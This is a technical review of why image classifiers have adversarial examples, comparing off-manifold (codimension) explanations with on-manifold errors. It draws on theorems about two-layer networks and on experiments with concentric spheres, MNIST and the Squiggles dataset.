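Real pixels are seldom exactly constant, and a little noise can make these failures worse. If the unused coordinates have noise of size σ, the weights that best fit N training points are of order 1/(σ√N), because the fit picks up chance correlations between the noise and the labels. With σ = 0.01, He and colleagues' formula gives weights of order 10 for 100 training points and of order 1 for about 10,000. For linear networks, they also show that the time gradient descent takes to approach the best weights grows like 1/σ². More noise reduces both the data and the training time needed, but it lowers accuracy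 on real inputs, and on a curved manifold it can push points of different classes into the same place.

### Correctness on the tube

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, treat curved manifolds and arbitrary classifiers. They require the right label throughout the tube of radius ε around the data manifold, so their adversary may start from any point on the manifold, not just a test image. They assume that each class has its own manifold and define the decision axis as the set of points whose nearest data lie on two or more class manifolds. The reach of the axis, r, is the smallest distance from the data to the axis. A classifier that uses the decision axis as its boundary labels the whole tube correctly whenever ε is less than r.

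The decision axis depends on the norm, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that this forces a trade-off between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness when the two classes lie on concentric spheres. The ℓ2 axis is the sphere halfway between them. To find a point on the ℓ∞ axis, they use a cube, which is a ball in ℓ∞ distance. They rest it on the north pole of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its top corners touch the outer sphere, so that its centre is equally far from both classes in ℓ∞ distance. In high dimensions a cube's corners are far from its centre, so they reach the outer sphere while the cube is still small. For radii of 1 and 3 in about 1,000 dimensions, the centre is 0.087 from the inner sphere by their formula, whereas the ℓ2 axis is 1 away. The centre's distance from the inner sphere falls like 1/√D in D dimensions, so a network with the best possible ℓ∞ boundary has ℓ2 adversarial examples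 very close to the data.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to explain why a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on ℓ∞ balls fell to 35% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks in independent tests. Others had attributed the drop to overfitting. The trade-off is unrelated to codimension, since a sphere's codimension is 1.

Their next theorems ask how many training points a method needs in order to be correct on the tube. They model adversarial training as a procedure that guarantees the right label within r of each training point and guarantees nothing elsewhere. They compare it with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point. Suppose every point of the manifold has a training point of its own class within δ. A point in the tube is then at most ε + δ from a training point of its own class. It is at least 2r − ε from every other class, because the classes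 are at least 2r apart. This gives two sufficient conditions:

- Training on balls works if ε + δ ≤ r, so δ can be as large as r − ε.
- The nearest-neighbour classifier works if ε + δ ≤ 2r − ε, so δ can be as large as 2(r − ε).

The nearest-neighbour classifier therefore works with gaps between training points twice as wide as the ball method allows, and on a d-dimensional manifold, doubling the gaps divides the number of points by about 2^d. For two flat parallel sheets, where the exact requirements are known, the ball method needs between 2^(d/2) and 2^d times as many training points, a ratio that depends only on the intrinsic dimension d. For d = 20, the ratio is between about a thousand and a million.

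Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show the effect of codimension by comparing volumes. They bound the share of the tube of radius ε around a manifold that balls of the same radius around n training points can fill. For a two-dimensional manifold of area A in D dimensions, the bound simplifies to 2πnε²/(DA). Their artificial dataset PLANES consists of two 20 × 20 squares facing each other at a distance of 2. With 450 training points on a grid, balls of radius 1 cover both squares completely, but in 500 dimensions they fill at most 0.7% of the tube of radius 1.

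The share is so small because, in high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer surface. At a distance t along the square from a training point, the ball of radius 1 reaches only to height √(1 − t²), so it misses the outer layer. The volume share therefore makes the danger look greater than it is. If every point of the squares has a training point within 0.25, the balls cover the entire tube of radius √(1 − 0.25²) = 0.97 in any codimension, even though they fill at most about 10% of the tube of radius 1 in 500 dimensions.

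### Experiments that raise the codimension

To test the role of codimension, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each. They raised the codimension by adding coordinates that were always zero. Although the circles stayed the same, normally trained networks became steadily less robust as the codimension rose, and most of the attacks pointed almost straight off the manifold. A nearest-neighbour classifier got nearly all of the same attacked inputs right.

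They then applied adversarial training with radius 1 to PLANES. Attacks shorter than 1 still succeeded, and the length needed to succeed fell as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 1,682 and then to 6,498 made the network more robust, but even with 6,498 points it was less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

The design of this experiment favours the theory because the test points lie at the centres of the grid squares, where the balls cover the tube least. With 450 training points, the balls barely reach the test points, so adversarial training guarantees almost no robustness there. But with 6,498 points, the balls cover the tube up to a radius of 0.97, so any failure well below that radius must come from mistakes inside the balls the network trained on.

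Nearest neighbours also did well on MNIST, though the comparison is uneven because the attack targeted the adversarially trained network it was compared with. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy on the attacked digits, while the network's accuracy fell to 0%. An attack designed for nearest neighbours did fool it, with digits that had started to look like the wrong class. The network kept its original answers on these digits, including one that it classified as a 0 with 91% confidence but that most people would probably read as an 8.

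Correctness on the tube can also require a larger network. The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces. Separating the two circles takes at least 3 straight segments, but separating their tubes takes at least 8 when ε = 0.9 and 23 when ε = 0.99, because the boundary must fit in the ring between the tubes, which narrows as ε grows. For concentric spheres, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the number of flat pieces needed grows exponentially with the dimension when ε is close to the reach.

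### Leftover weights in a two-layer network

The covering theorems permit any behaviour outside the balls and so do not explain why a network would be wrong there. In the circle experiment, all but two coordinates are always zero, which makes leftover weights an obvious suspect. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that such weights do make a network vulnerable. Their network has m hidden neurons and computes

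N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x).

The output weights uᵢ are fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m, and training changes only the first-layer vectors wᵢ, whose entries are initialized with variance 1/D. Melamed and colleagues assume that all training data lie on a d-dimensional linear subspace and place no other condition on the data or the labels.

Each vector wᵢ has a part along the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. Every gradient update to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs, all of which lie in the subspace, so the perpendicular part never changes. At a data point where k of the m neurons are active, the perpendicular part of the network's gradient is a sum of k random vectors. Melamed and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−g/16), its length is at least

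√( kg / (2mD) ).

They report that 153 principal components, the directions of greatest variance, hold 95% of the variance of MNIST. If the data lay exactly in that 153-dimensional subspace and half the neurons were active, the bound would be 0.45. Whether this is large depends on the size of the network's output. The gradient of the logistic loss falls exponentially as the output grows, so training effectively stops once the output reaches about log²D. If the network's gradient has constant size, a perturbation of length about log²D can cancel that output. For large D, this is much shorter than a typical input, which has length √D.

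A large gradient at one point does not guarantee that the label changes further on, so Melamed and colleagues also construct a perturbation explicitly. To flip a positive label, they add the perpendicular parts of all neurons with negative output weights and subtract those of the others. In high dimensions random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so this raises the input to every negative neuron without raising the input to any positive one. The direction is the same for every input with that label, and reversing it flips negative labels. The length needed is at most

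8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(D/g),

where k′ counts the active neurons whose sign opposes the current label. As in the linear example with the usual scaling, the ℓ2 length stops falling once most directions are unused, because √(D/g) is then close to 1.

This theorem requires g ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²D), which allows at most 3 hidden neurons for inputs the size of an MNIST image and at most 8 for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and the gradient bound does not require it.

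If leftover weights are the cause, shrinking them should make the network more robust. Melamed and colleagues prove that the perpendicular gradient is proportional to the size of the starting weights. Weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, also shrinks the leftover part exponentially. They tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network on MNIST images projected onto 32 principal components. The network became more robust to perpendicular and unrestricted attacks, but its robustness to attacks within the subspace hardly changed.

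### Clusters that differ off the signal subspace

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar and colleagues locate the weakness in something the network learns. Their data come in k clusters, each with one of two labels. A d-dimensional signal x enters the D-dimensional space through a matrix M that preserves distances, and the observed input is

Mx + ζ + ω,

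where ω is noise of length at most 1. The shift ζ is the same for every input in a cluster but differs at random between clusters, with variance τ² in each coordinate. It could stand for something like a background that tends to accompany one kind of object. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another.

By an earlier theorem, training both layers of a two-layer ReLU network to convergence makes each first-layer weight vector a weighted sum of the training inputs. Haldar and colleagues call the part of this vector along the signal subspace the "authentic weights". They call the rest, which contains only shifts and noise, "volatile biases" because it acts almost like a constant within one cluster. The volatile biases do no harm on real inputs, but an adversary can change the input components they respond to without changing the signal.

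The network classifies ordinary inputs correctly with high probability, yet Haldar and colleagues prove that two kinds of attack exist. Up to constant factors, their ℓ2 lengths are at most

- d / (c√(kgτ²)) for an attack off the signal subspace, and
- √(d/k) / c for an attack within it,

where c is the share of clusters that belong to the smaller class. The first bound falls as g grows if τ is fixed. But the assumption of nearly perpendicular clusters allows τ² to be at most of order d/D. At that size the shifts are about as long as the cluster centres, and the first bound levels off at √(d/k)/c, the same as the second. In ℓ2 distance, a high codimension therefore does not make the off-manifold attack shorter than the on-manifold one in this theory. In ℓ∞ distance it does, since the bound for the off-manifold attack goes to zero roughly like √(d·log g / g).

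Experiments are consistent with this theory. When Haldar and colleagues added progressively wider grey borders to MNIST images, which increases the ambient dimension D without changing the distances between images, the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the network shrank and then levelled off. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in images 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed, but vulnerability to ℓ∞ attacks rose with resolution. That result is harder to interpret, because the same ℓ∞ budget permits an ℓ2 change five times as large at 320 pixels as at 64.

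### Vulnerability without unused directions

What makes the ℓ2 attacks short in these bounds is k, the number of clusters. *Feature Averaging* (2024) gives a mechanism. It proves that gradient descent on well-separated clusters can produce a network that uses one neuron for all the positive clusters together and another for all the negative ones. Take k perpendicular centres of length √d, half of them positive, and let the score be the match with the sum of the positive centres minus the match with the sum of the negative ones, with negative matches set to zero. At a positive centre the score is d. Moving a distance t away from all positive centres and towards all negative ones lowers the first match by t√(kd)/2 and raises the second by as much. The score reaches zero when

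t = √(d/k).

The cluster centres are √(2d) apart, so a classifier that kept the clusters separate could withstand changes of up to about √(d/2). With 100 clusters, the averaging network fails at a seventh of that distance.

This attack lies within the space spanned by the cluster centres, so it needs no unused coordinates. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) had already proved, for similar clusters, that training to convergence produces non-robust networks even though robust ones exist. Adversarial examples can therefore exist without high codimension, although it provides additional directions for them.

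### Whether the weakness survives full convergence

Haldar and colleagues argue that the weakness Melamed and colleagues describe comes from stopping training early. Under the logistic loss, the weights keep growing after the network has fitted the data. The leftover part stays the same size, so it becomes negligible relative to the trained part in the limit. The weakness from cluster shifts remains because the converged solution contains the shifts.

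The linear example shows how slowly the first weakness can vanish. Suppose the signal is ±50, about √D for 2,501 coordinates, and the leftover weights have a combined length of 1. When the signal weight reaches 0.2, the score is 10 and the loss is already below 0.0001, but the distance to the boundary is only 9.8, compared with 50 if the leftover weights were zero. Raising the distance to 49 requires a score of 246, which would take gradient descent more than 10^100 steps with a step size of 1. Haldar and colleagues are right about the limit, but Melamed and colleagues' result describes the networks people can train. Haldar and colleagues accept that finite training matters in practice but deny that it is the main cause. In their simulations, smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly.

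In a follow-up, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), Haldar, Xing and colleagues give slow training a larger role. They redefine the off-manifold directions as those in which the data vary little. In their illustration, wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but a hummingbird can have shorter wings than a large insect. Telling those two apart requires a feature that varies little, the presence of a beak. They prove that gradient descent needs about (σ∥/σ⊥)² times as many steps to learn the weights for low-variance directions, where σ∥ and σ⊥ are the spreads of the data in the on-manifold and off-manifold directions. A hundredfold difference in spread means ten thousand times as many steps. The loss can become small before those weights are learned, which they call an "illusion of convergence".

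The proofs cover logistic regression and two-layer networks without ReLU units. These classifiers are linear, and training them to convergence leads to the boundary with the widest margin, which is also the most robust linear boundary. The averaging example shows that two-layer ReLU networks have no such guarantee, so the two papers by Haldar's group can reach opposite conclusions about convergence without contradicting each other.

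The follow-up tested the prediction by training ReLU networks on unaltered images for up to 1,000 passes through MNIST and 4,000 through CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy kept rising long after the loss had reached almost zero. On MNIST, it reached about 80% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 with an optimiser that takes larger steps in directions where the loss is flat. On CIFAR-10, it reached about 60% at a radius of 8/255. Robust accuracy did not improve in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training.

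The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the 47% that the paper quotes for adversarial training, which is a reason for caution because the tests used only projected gradient attacks. After such long training, the loss is so flat that its gradient can almost vanish, and these attacks may then fail even where adversarial examples exist. Confirming the figure would require attacks that do not rely on this gradient.

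The follow-up also points to a difficulty for the codimension explanation. If unused directions were the whole cause, projecting images onto their main principal components should make networks robust, but it did not in earlier experiments.

Adversarial training fits both accounts, because it changes the weights that ordinary training leaves alone. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the worst perturbation in a ball of radius ε lowers the score of the correct label by ε‖w‖. Those weights add to ‖w‖ but contribute nothing on real data, so adversarial training pushes them towards zero. The covering argument of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell applies to flexible networks, which, unlike linear classifiers, can make separate errors between the balls.

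### What remains unproved for deep networks

The theorems on trained networks assume two layers, a flat data manifold and, for the results on clusters, nearly perpendicular cluster centres. Flatness may be the most important assumption, because a curved manifold can have few dimensions and still extend into many directions of the surrounding space, just as a circle has dimension 1 but spans a plane. Neighbour-based estimates put the dimension of MNIST at around 13, but it takes 153 principal components to capture 95% of its variance. Many directions that are perpendicular to the manifold at one image therefore lie along it at another, and training does change the weights in those directions. Melamed and colleagues list it as an open problem to determine under what conditions a trained network has small perpendicular adversarial examples on a general manifold.

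The theory partly covers deep networks, but only untrained ones. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that in a convolutional network with random weights and a fixed number of layers, one gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√D changes the predicted label with probability at least 95%. For a CIFAR-10 image, this length is 1.8% of the image's length, up to an unknown constant factor. The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and layers that do not widen much. It does not use a data manifold. The result would be relevant to trained networks if training left enough of the randomness in place off the manifold. Melamed and colleagues prove this for the first layer of their shallow network, but nobody has proved it for deep networks.

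In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) prove that ordinary training finds an optimally robust classifier for Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres if the network uses a polynomial version of ReLU, which raises each positive value to a power. A likely reason is that one strong match then outweighs many weak ones, so an adversary gains little by moving slightly towards every wrong cluster at once. The vulnerability in the earlier theorems therefore comes from combining perpendicular clusters with a particular activation function, rather than from the clusters alone.

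Some recent explanations do not start from the manifold. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. Their small model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units. When they made the features rarer, the model packed more of them together and generally became easier to attack, while adversarial training reduced the packing. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training. The adversarially trained versions were easier to decompose into separate features, which suggests less superposition. Superposition resembles the averaging network, where one neuron serves many clusters, and it could operate alongside leftover weights. *Solving adversarial examples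 requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also derives off-manifold adversarial examples from a more general theory.

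## Experiments on artificial data whose manifold is known exactly

After an attack has changed a photograph, nobody can check with certainty whether the result is still on the data manifold. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that different lenses distort pictures differently and that compression leaves marks, so an odd-looking image might still be a real one. Labels can also be uncertain, as with an ImageNet picture that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. Artificial data remove both doubts, because if a known formula produces every input, a researcher can compute whether an altered input could have come from the formula and what its true label is. The researcher can also generate as much training data as computing time allows.

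Datasets whose manifolds are known exactly are less realistic than natural ones, and their manifolds often have fewer dimensions. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) constructs image manifolds whose geometry can be computed accurately, but the method works only up to 4 or 5 dimensions, fewer than any of the estimates for MNIST or CIFAR-10. Two other experiments used far more dimensions, and their results seem to conflict. On a pair of spheres, an attack that never left the manifold found errors close to typical points, whereas attacks on drawings of curves rarely succeeded unless they left the manifold.

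### Two concentric spheres

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used two spheres with the same centre in 500-dimensional space. Points at distance 1 from the centre belong to one class and points at distance 1.3 to the other. They generated each random point by drawing 500 Gaussian numbers and scaling the resulting vector to length 1 or 1.3. A boundary at distance 1.15 separates the classes perfectly, with a margin of 0.15 on each side.

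They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It made no errors. To look for errors that random testing had missed, they used a projected gradient attack whose projection step returns the point to its own sphere:

x ← r · (x + s) / ‖x + s‖

Here s is a small step that raises the predicted probability of the wrong class, and r is the radius of the sphere, 1 or 1.3. The true label depends only on the radius, so the attack cannot change it. The data are spread evenly over each sphere, so the attacked point is as probable as the original.

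This attack did find errors. When Gilmer and colleagues stopped it at the first misclassified point, that point was on average 0.18 from the random starting point, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart. Under the class-manifold definition, a class with such an error has 0% robust accuracy, even if 10 million random tests found no errors.

The nearest errors were nevertheless off the manifold. When the attack could move into the gap between the spheres, the nearest point that the network assigned to the outer class was on average 0.080 from the starting point and 1.07 from the centre, which corresponds to a move of about 0.07 outwards and 0.04 sideways. The attack therefore moved mainly in the one direction that leaves the sphere, although 499 directions stay on it.

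Gilmer and colleagues found no errors when the dimension was about 60 or lower, but that threshold may partly reflect the attack they used. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, argue that gradient attacks miss on-manifold errors in low dimensions. They instead used an evolutionary search, which tries random variations and builds on the most damaging ones. Their data filled two cubes, one with every coordinate between −10 and 10 and the other with every coordinate between 20 and 40. Any single coordinate is enough to tell the cubes apart, by whether it exceeds 15. Yet in 20 dimensions, even when networks had over 99% accuracy, the search could reach errors from nearly every test point unless the training set was very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training points needed for robustness almost a hundredfold,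 and in 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough.

Robustness also depended on the random starting weights. After finding a robust network in 20 dimensions, Madan and colleagues retrained it on new samples, and the search succeeded from only 8% of test points. When they kept the original samples but changed the starting weights, the search succeeded from 99%.

### Wrong coefficients that cancel out

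A simpler network shows how a classifier can be nearly perfect on random points and still have errors nearby. Gilmer and colleagues' quadratic network has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. Its output can be rewritten as

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input and the coefficients αᵢ depend on the weights. A positive output means "outer sphere". On the inner sphere the squares sum to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients, and it can never exceed 1 if no coefficient does. On the outer sphere the squares sum to 1.69, so every coefficient must be at least 1/1.69, or 0.592. The network is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.592 and 1.

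With 50 million training points, all of the network's coefficients were within the range. With a fixed training set of 1 million points, the network again made no errors in 20 million random tests, but most of its coefficients were outside the range.

To see why random tests miss this, suppose that half the coefficients are 0.5 and half are 1.1, so that every one is wrong. A random point on either sphere has about half its squared length in each group, so its sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer, well on the correct side of 1 in both cases. With 500 coordinates, the split is so close to even that fewer than one random point in 10²⁵ gets the wrong label. An adversary can move a point on the inner sphere until five sixths of its squared length is in the group with coefficient 1.1, which brings the sum to 1. A typical point has to move only 0.36 along the sphere to get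 there.

Training does not necessarily push the coefficients back into range. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network from a perfect set of coefficients and continued training. The average loss fell, the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. This happened because higher confidence on typical points lowers the average loss even when accuracy is already perfect.

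A network too small to classify every point correctly can also make no errors in tests. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units is necessarily insensitive to at least half of the input directions, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rates at 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer.

### How far away errors can be

For the spheres, the error rate alone limits how far a typical point can be from an error. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and n the ambient dimension. Gilmer and colleagues show that the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error on the sphere is at most about

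Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

By an isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, among error sets of a given size, a cap (the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut) is farthest on average from the other points. In high dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is close to Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap that covers a fraction μ of the sphere begins at height Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator. Almost all points lie near the equator, so this height is also roughly their distance from the cap.

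With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √500 is 22.4, so the mean distance is at most about 0.10.

| Error rate | Limit on mean distance, 500 dimensions | Limit on mean distance, 50,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.057 | 0.0057 |
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.0104 |
| 0.01% | 0.166 | 0.0166 |
| 0.0001% | 0.213 | 0.0213 |

Improving robustness to on-manifold attacks therefore requires a large reduction in the error rate. Doubling the distance from 0.104 requires cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000.

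Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with the results of the quadratic network, a small ReLU network and a ReLU network with eight layers and over 29 million parameters, using training sets that ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. All three types stayed close to the limit when their error rates were high enough to measure. Their errors were about as far from typical points as the geometry allows, so the networks were not unusually fragile for their accuracy.

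The network that made no errors in 20 million tests falls short of the limit. Its error rate on the inner sphere is almost certainly below one in a million, which puts the limit at 0.213 or more, but the measured distance was 0.18. The true distance could be even smaller, because the attack may have missed closer errors.

The limit disappears when the error rate is exactly zero, and the perfect quadratic network has no adversarial examples on the spheres. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) that the result shows adversarial examples exist there even for an optimal classifier. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another counterexample, a classifier that uses a feature built from distances between points. After training on a modest amount of data, it makes almost no errors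 on the spheres even under attack.

### Why the limit does not explain MNIST

If the same rule held for photographs or digits, small test errors would be enough to explain adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST by constructing an error set that is small but far from most images. They placed a hyperplane perpendicular to the direction in which MNIST images vary most, so that 1% of the training images lay beyond it. 1% of the test images also lay beyond it, and the mean distance from the test images to that region was 6.59.

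Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network that had a lower error rate of 0.7%, but a mean distance of only 1.3 to the nearest error. An error rate of about 1% therefore doesn't require errors to be as close as they are in trained networks. A more robust network from another group had an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated mean distance of 5.0, though Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat lower.

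The difference comes from the shape of the data. A sphere extends equally far in all directions, so all caps of the same size are equally far away. MNIST varies mostly along about 100 directions and hardly at all along the rest. When Gilmer and colleagues cut across one of the low-variance directions, the region beyond the cut contained only 0.01% of the images, but its mean distance was 0.084. This error set is a hundred times smaller than the 1% set but nearly 80 times closer. It is closer because of the direction of the cut, which matches the earlier theories that attribute the weakness to directions where the data barely vary.

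These MNIST distances are ordinary distances in pixel space, so the nearest point beyond a cut need not look like a digit. An adversary confined to real digits would have to move at least as far, which strengthens the counterexample. Zhao also thinks the geometry of spheres alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

### Squiggles

Kindermans and Staats wanted artificial data that people can see and judge. Each image in their Squiggles dataset is 60×60 greyscale and shows a single curve, and the label records whether the curve crosses itself. A latent code determines 100 points along the curve. A program computes the label by joining these points with straight lines and checking for a crossing, and draws the image by setting each pixel's brightness according to its distance from the nearest point.

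In the main version, SineNet, the code holds 1,200 numbers, which set the strength, frequency and phase of 300 waves that add up to the curve. But the image depends only on the 200 coordinates of the 100 points, so the intrinsic dimension is at most 200, and at least 3,400 of the 3,600 ambient directions lead off the manifold.

ResNet-34, a standard image network, reached 98.75% accuracy after training on 66 million images without repeating any, about 55 times as many images as ImageNet contains. The same training procedure reached 89.35% with about 33,000 images and 97.95% with about 2 million.

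Kindermans and Staats's on-manifold attack changes the latent code and then recomputes the true label. The network's answer counts as an error only if it differs from the new label. They tried nine attack sizes from 0.01875 to 4.8. The most effective was 0.075, which reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 94.8%. A change of 0.075 spread over the whole code moves each number by only about 0.002.

Larger latent attacks reduced accuracy less. They changed the true label more often and sometimes produced a curve that was easier to classify. But a large latent ball contains every smaller one around the same code, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius. The higher accuracies measured at larger radii must mean that the attack failed to find some errors, and 94.8% is only an upper limit on robust accuracy for those larger balls.

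An attack on the pixels was far more damaging, reducing accuracy to 12.86% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15. Spread evenly, this budget changes each pixel by 0.0025, less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image, and Kindermans and Staats report that such changes are very hard to see. The attacks added a faint checkerboard to the image. The drawing procedure sets brightness only by distance from the curve, so it cannot produce this pattern, and the attacked images are therefore off the manifold.

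A change of data distribution alone did not cause such failures. A second version of the dataset, Taylor, produces visibly smoother curves from only 14 numbers. When Kindermans and Staats trained a network on either version and tested it on the other, accuracy stayed above 97%.

### Which curves the network gets wrong

Because the classes meet, Kindermans and Staats could also measure how hard each image is to classify. A curve that almost touches itself is close to the true boundary between the classes, and a small change to its code can create or remove a crossing. They estimated the distance to this boundary by attacking the code at each of the nine sizes and recording the smallest size that changed the true label. They took the direction of the attack from a network trained on the Taylor curves, to avoid repeating the mistakes of the network under study. The estimate is an upper bound,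 since a smaller change may also cross the boundary.

About 6% of all test images were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the images that the network misclassified without any attack. In those misclassified images, the crossing is often hard for a person to spot. The errors that the latent attack found were closer to the boundary than typical images, but farther from it than the images misclassified without an attack.

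The pixel attack, by contrast, fooled the ordinary network on images distributed like the test set as a whole, and many of them had a large loop and an obvious crossing. The paper's title uses the word "excusable" because a person might make the same mistakes as the network on the manifold, but not the ones just off it.

### Noise training and larger images

Kindermans and Staats then included the surroundings of the manifold in training by adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel of the training images. This raised accuracy under the pixel attack of size 0.15 from 12.86% to 92.84% and so reduced the error rate by 92%. The remaining errors were about as close to the true boundary as ordinary mistakes.

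They describe the noise as inflating the manifold like a balloon, so that the attacked images fall inside it. This is true of the probability density, which is highest near the clean image. But noise of this size in 3,600 dimensions has a length of about 4.8 and varies little around that value, so hardly any noisy training image lies within 0.15 of its clean original. The improvement therefore cannot come simply from training on images in the attacked region. The network must have extended inwards what it learned from images about 4.8 away.

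After noise training, the remaining attacks looked more meaningful because they concentrated on the relevant part of the curve instead of spreading a checkerboard over the image. Kindermans and Staats used the known drawing procedure to split each attack into a part along the manifold and a part off it. Most of the attack's effect still came from the off-manifold part. A change that looks meaningful to a person can therefore still be mostly off-manifold, and noise training had reduced the weakness to off-manifold changes without removing it.

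A repeat of the experiment used 120×120 images. The curves still had at most 200 degrees of freedom, but the ambient dimension rose to 14,400. Accuracy without an attack rose to 99.59%, and the strongest latent attack lowered it only to 98.62%. But the network produced by ordinary training was more vulnerable to pixel attacks than before. The codimension theory would predict this combination of better performance on the manifold and greater vulnerability off it.

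With noise training, the larger images gave 96.50% accuracy at a pixel budget of 0.15 and 88.52% at 0.30. Kindermans and Staats prefer to compare the second figure with the earlier 92.84%, since four times as many pixels need twice the ℓ2 budget for the same change per pixel. By that standard, robustness fell slightly. But the line is about one pixel wide at both resolutions, so the length of an image as a vector grows by at most about √2. A budget scaled to that length would be at most about 0.21, between the two they tested. The results therefore don't show whether the noise-trained network became less robust at the higher resolution.

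### Why the two experiments differ

The most obvious difference between the spheres and Squiggles is codimension. The spheres have codimension 1, so a random change at any point has 99.8% of its squared length along the manifold. On Squiggles the share is at most 5.6%. An adversary has only one direction off the manifold on the spheres, but thousands on Squiggles that training never covered.

Codimension alone cannot explain the on-manifold errors, though. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's two circles also have codimension 1 when they lie in a plane, but 88% of attacks on them pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the manifold. A thousand points cover a circle densely, whereas no dataset can cover a sphere with 499 intrinsic dimensions. Even with 25 million training points on the inner sphere, a new point is typically about 1.2 from the nearest training point, four times the gap between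 the classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell accordingly describe the spheres as under-sampled.

This also explains why nearest neighbours, which did well on the circles, fail here. Two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one. The training point nearest to an outer-sphere point is therefore usually in the wrong class.

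The two on-manifold attacks also differed greatly in size. If we enlarge the inner sphere until each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1, its radius becomes 22.4 and the mean distance to an error grows from 0.18 to 4.0. Most of the numbers in a SineNet code also have a standard deviation of 1, but the most effective latent attack moved the code by only 0.075, about a fiftieth of that distance. The sphere network could well have looked robust to an attack that small.

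The geometry that limits robustness on the spheres should also limit it on Squiggles at larger latent radii. At an error rate of 1.25%, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, adjusted for the uniform wave phases, implies that at least 37% of codes lie within 4.8 of an error. Accuracy under the latent attack of size 4.8 was still at least 94.8%, so the attack must have missed most of those errors. Some of them may have a different true label from the starting curve, and a change of 4.8 can alter the curve visibly. They would matter only to an adversary who is allowed to change how the curve looks.

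That distinction has no counterpart on the spheres, because nobody can look at a list of 500 numbers and say whether a change of 0.18 is perceptible. The distance is small only relative to the distance between random points. The classes are also 0.3 apart on the spheres, so no point on the manifold is a borderline case and every on-manifold error is a clear mistake. On Squiggles, on-manifold errors gather where the classes meet. Stutz and colleagues, whose FONTS dataset consists of rendered letters, also assumed separate classes. Kindermans and Staats object that real classes can overlap, as when a handwritten 7 is indistinguishable from a 1.

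In both experiments, leaving the manifold made an attack easier. On the spheres it roughly halved the distance to the nearest error, and on Squiggles it raised the attack's success rate from a few per cent of images to most of them.

### What carries over to photographs

The sphere experiments disprove the general claim that adversarial examples must lie off the data manifold. They also show that millions of random tests can miss on-manifold errors that an attack finds easily. They cannot show how close such errors are to real photographs, because the limit on distance depends on the sphere's uniformity and already fails for the MNIST example.

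Squiggles is closer to photographs in codimension, since nearly all directions lead off its manifold, as they do for CIFAR-10. Experiments on it show that a network can fail on most images just off the manifold while making few and mostly borderline errors on it. But this result comes from 66 million images with perfect labels. Photograph datasets are smaller, their labels are less certain, and their manifold is likely to be harder to learn, so on-manifold errors could make up a larger share of the problem.

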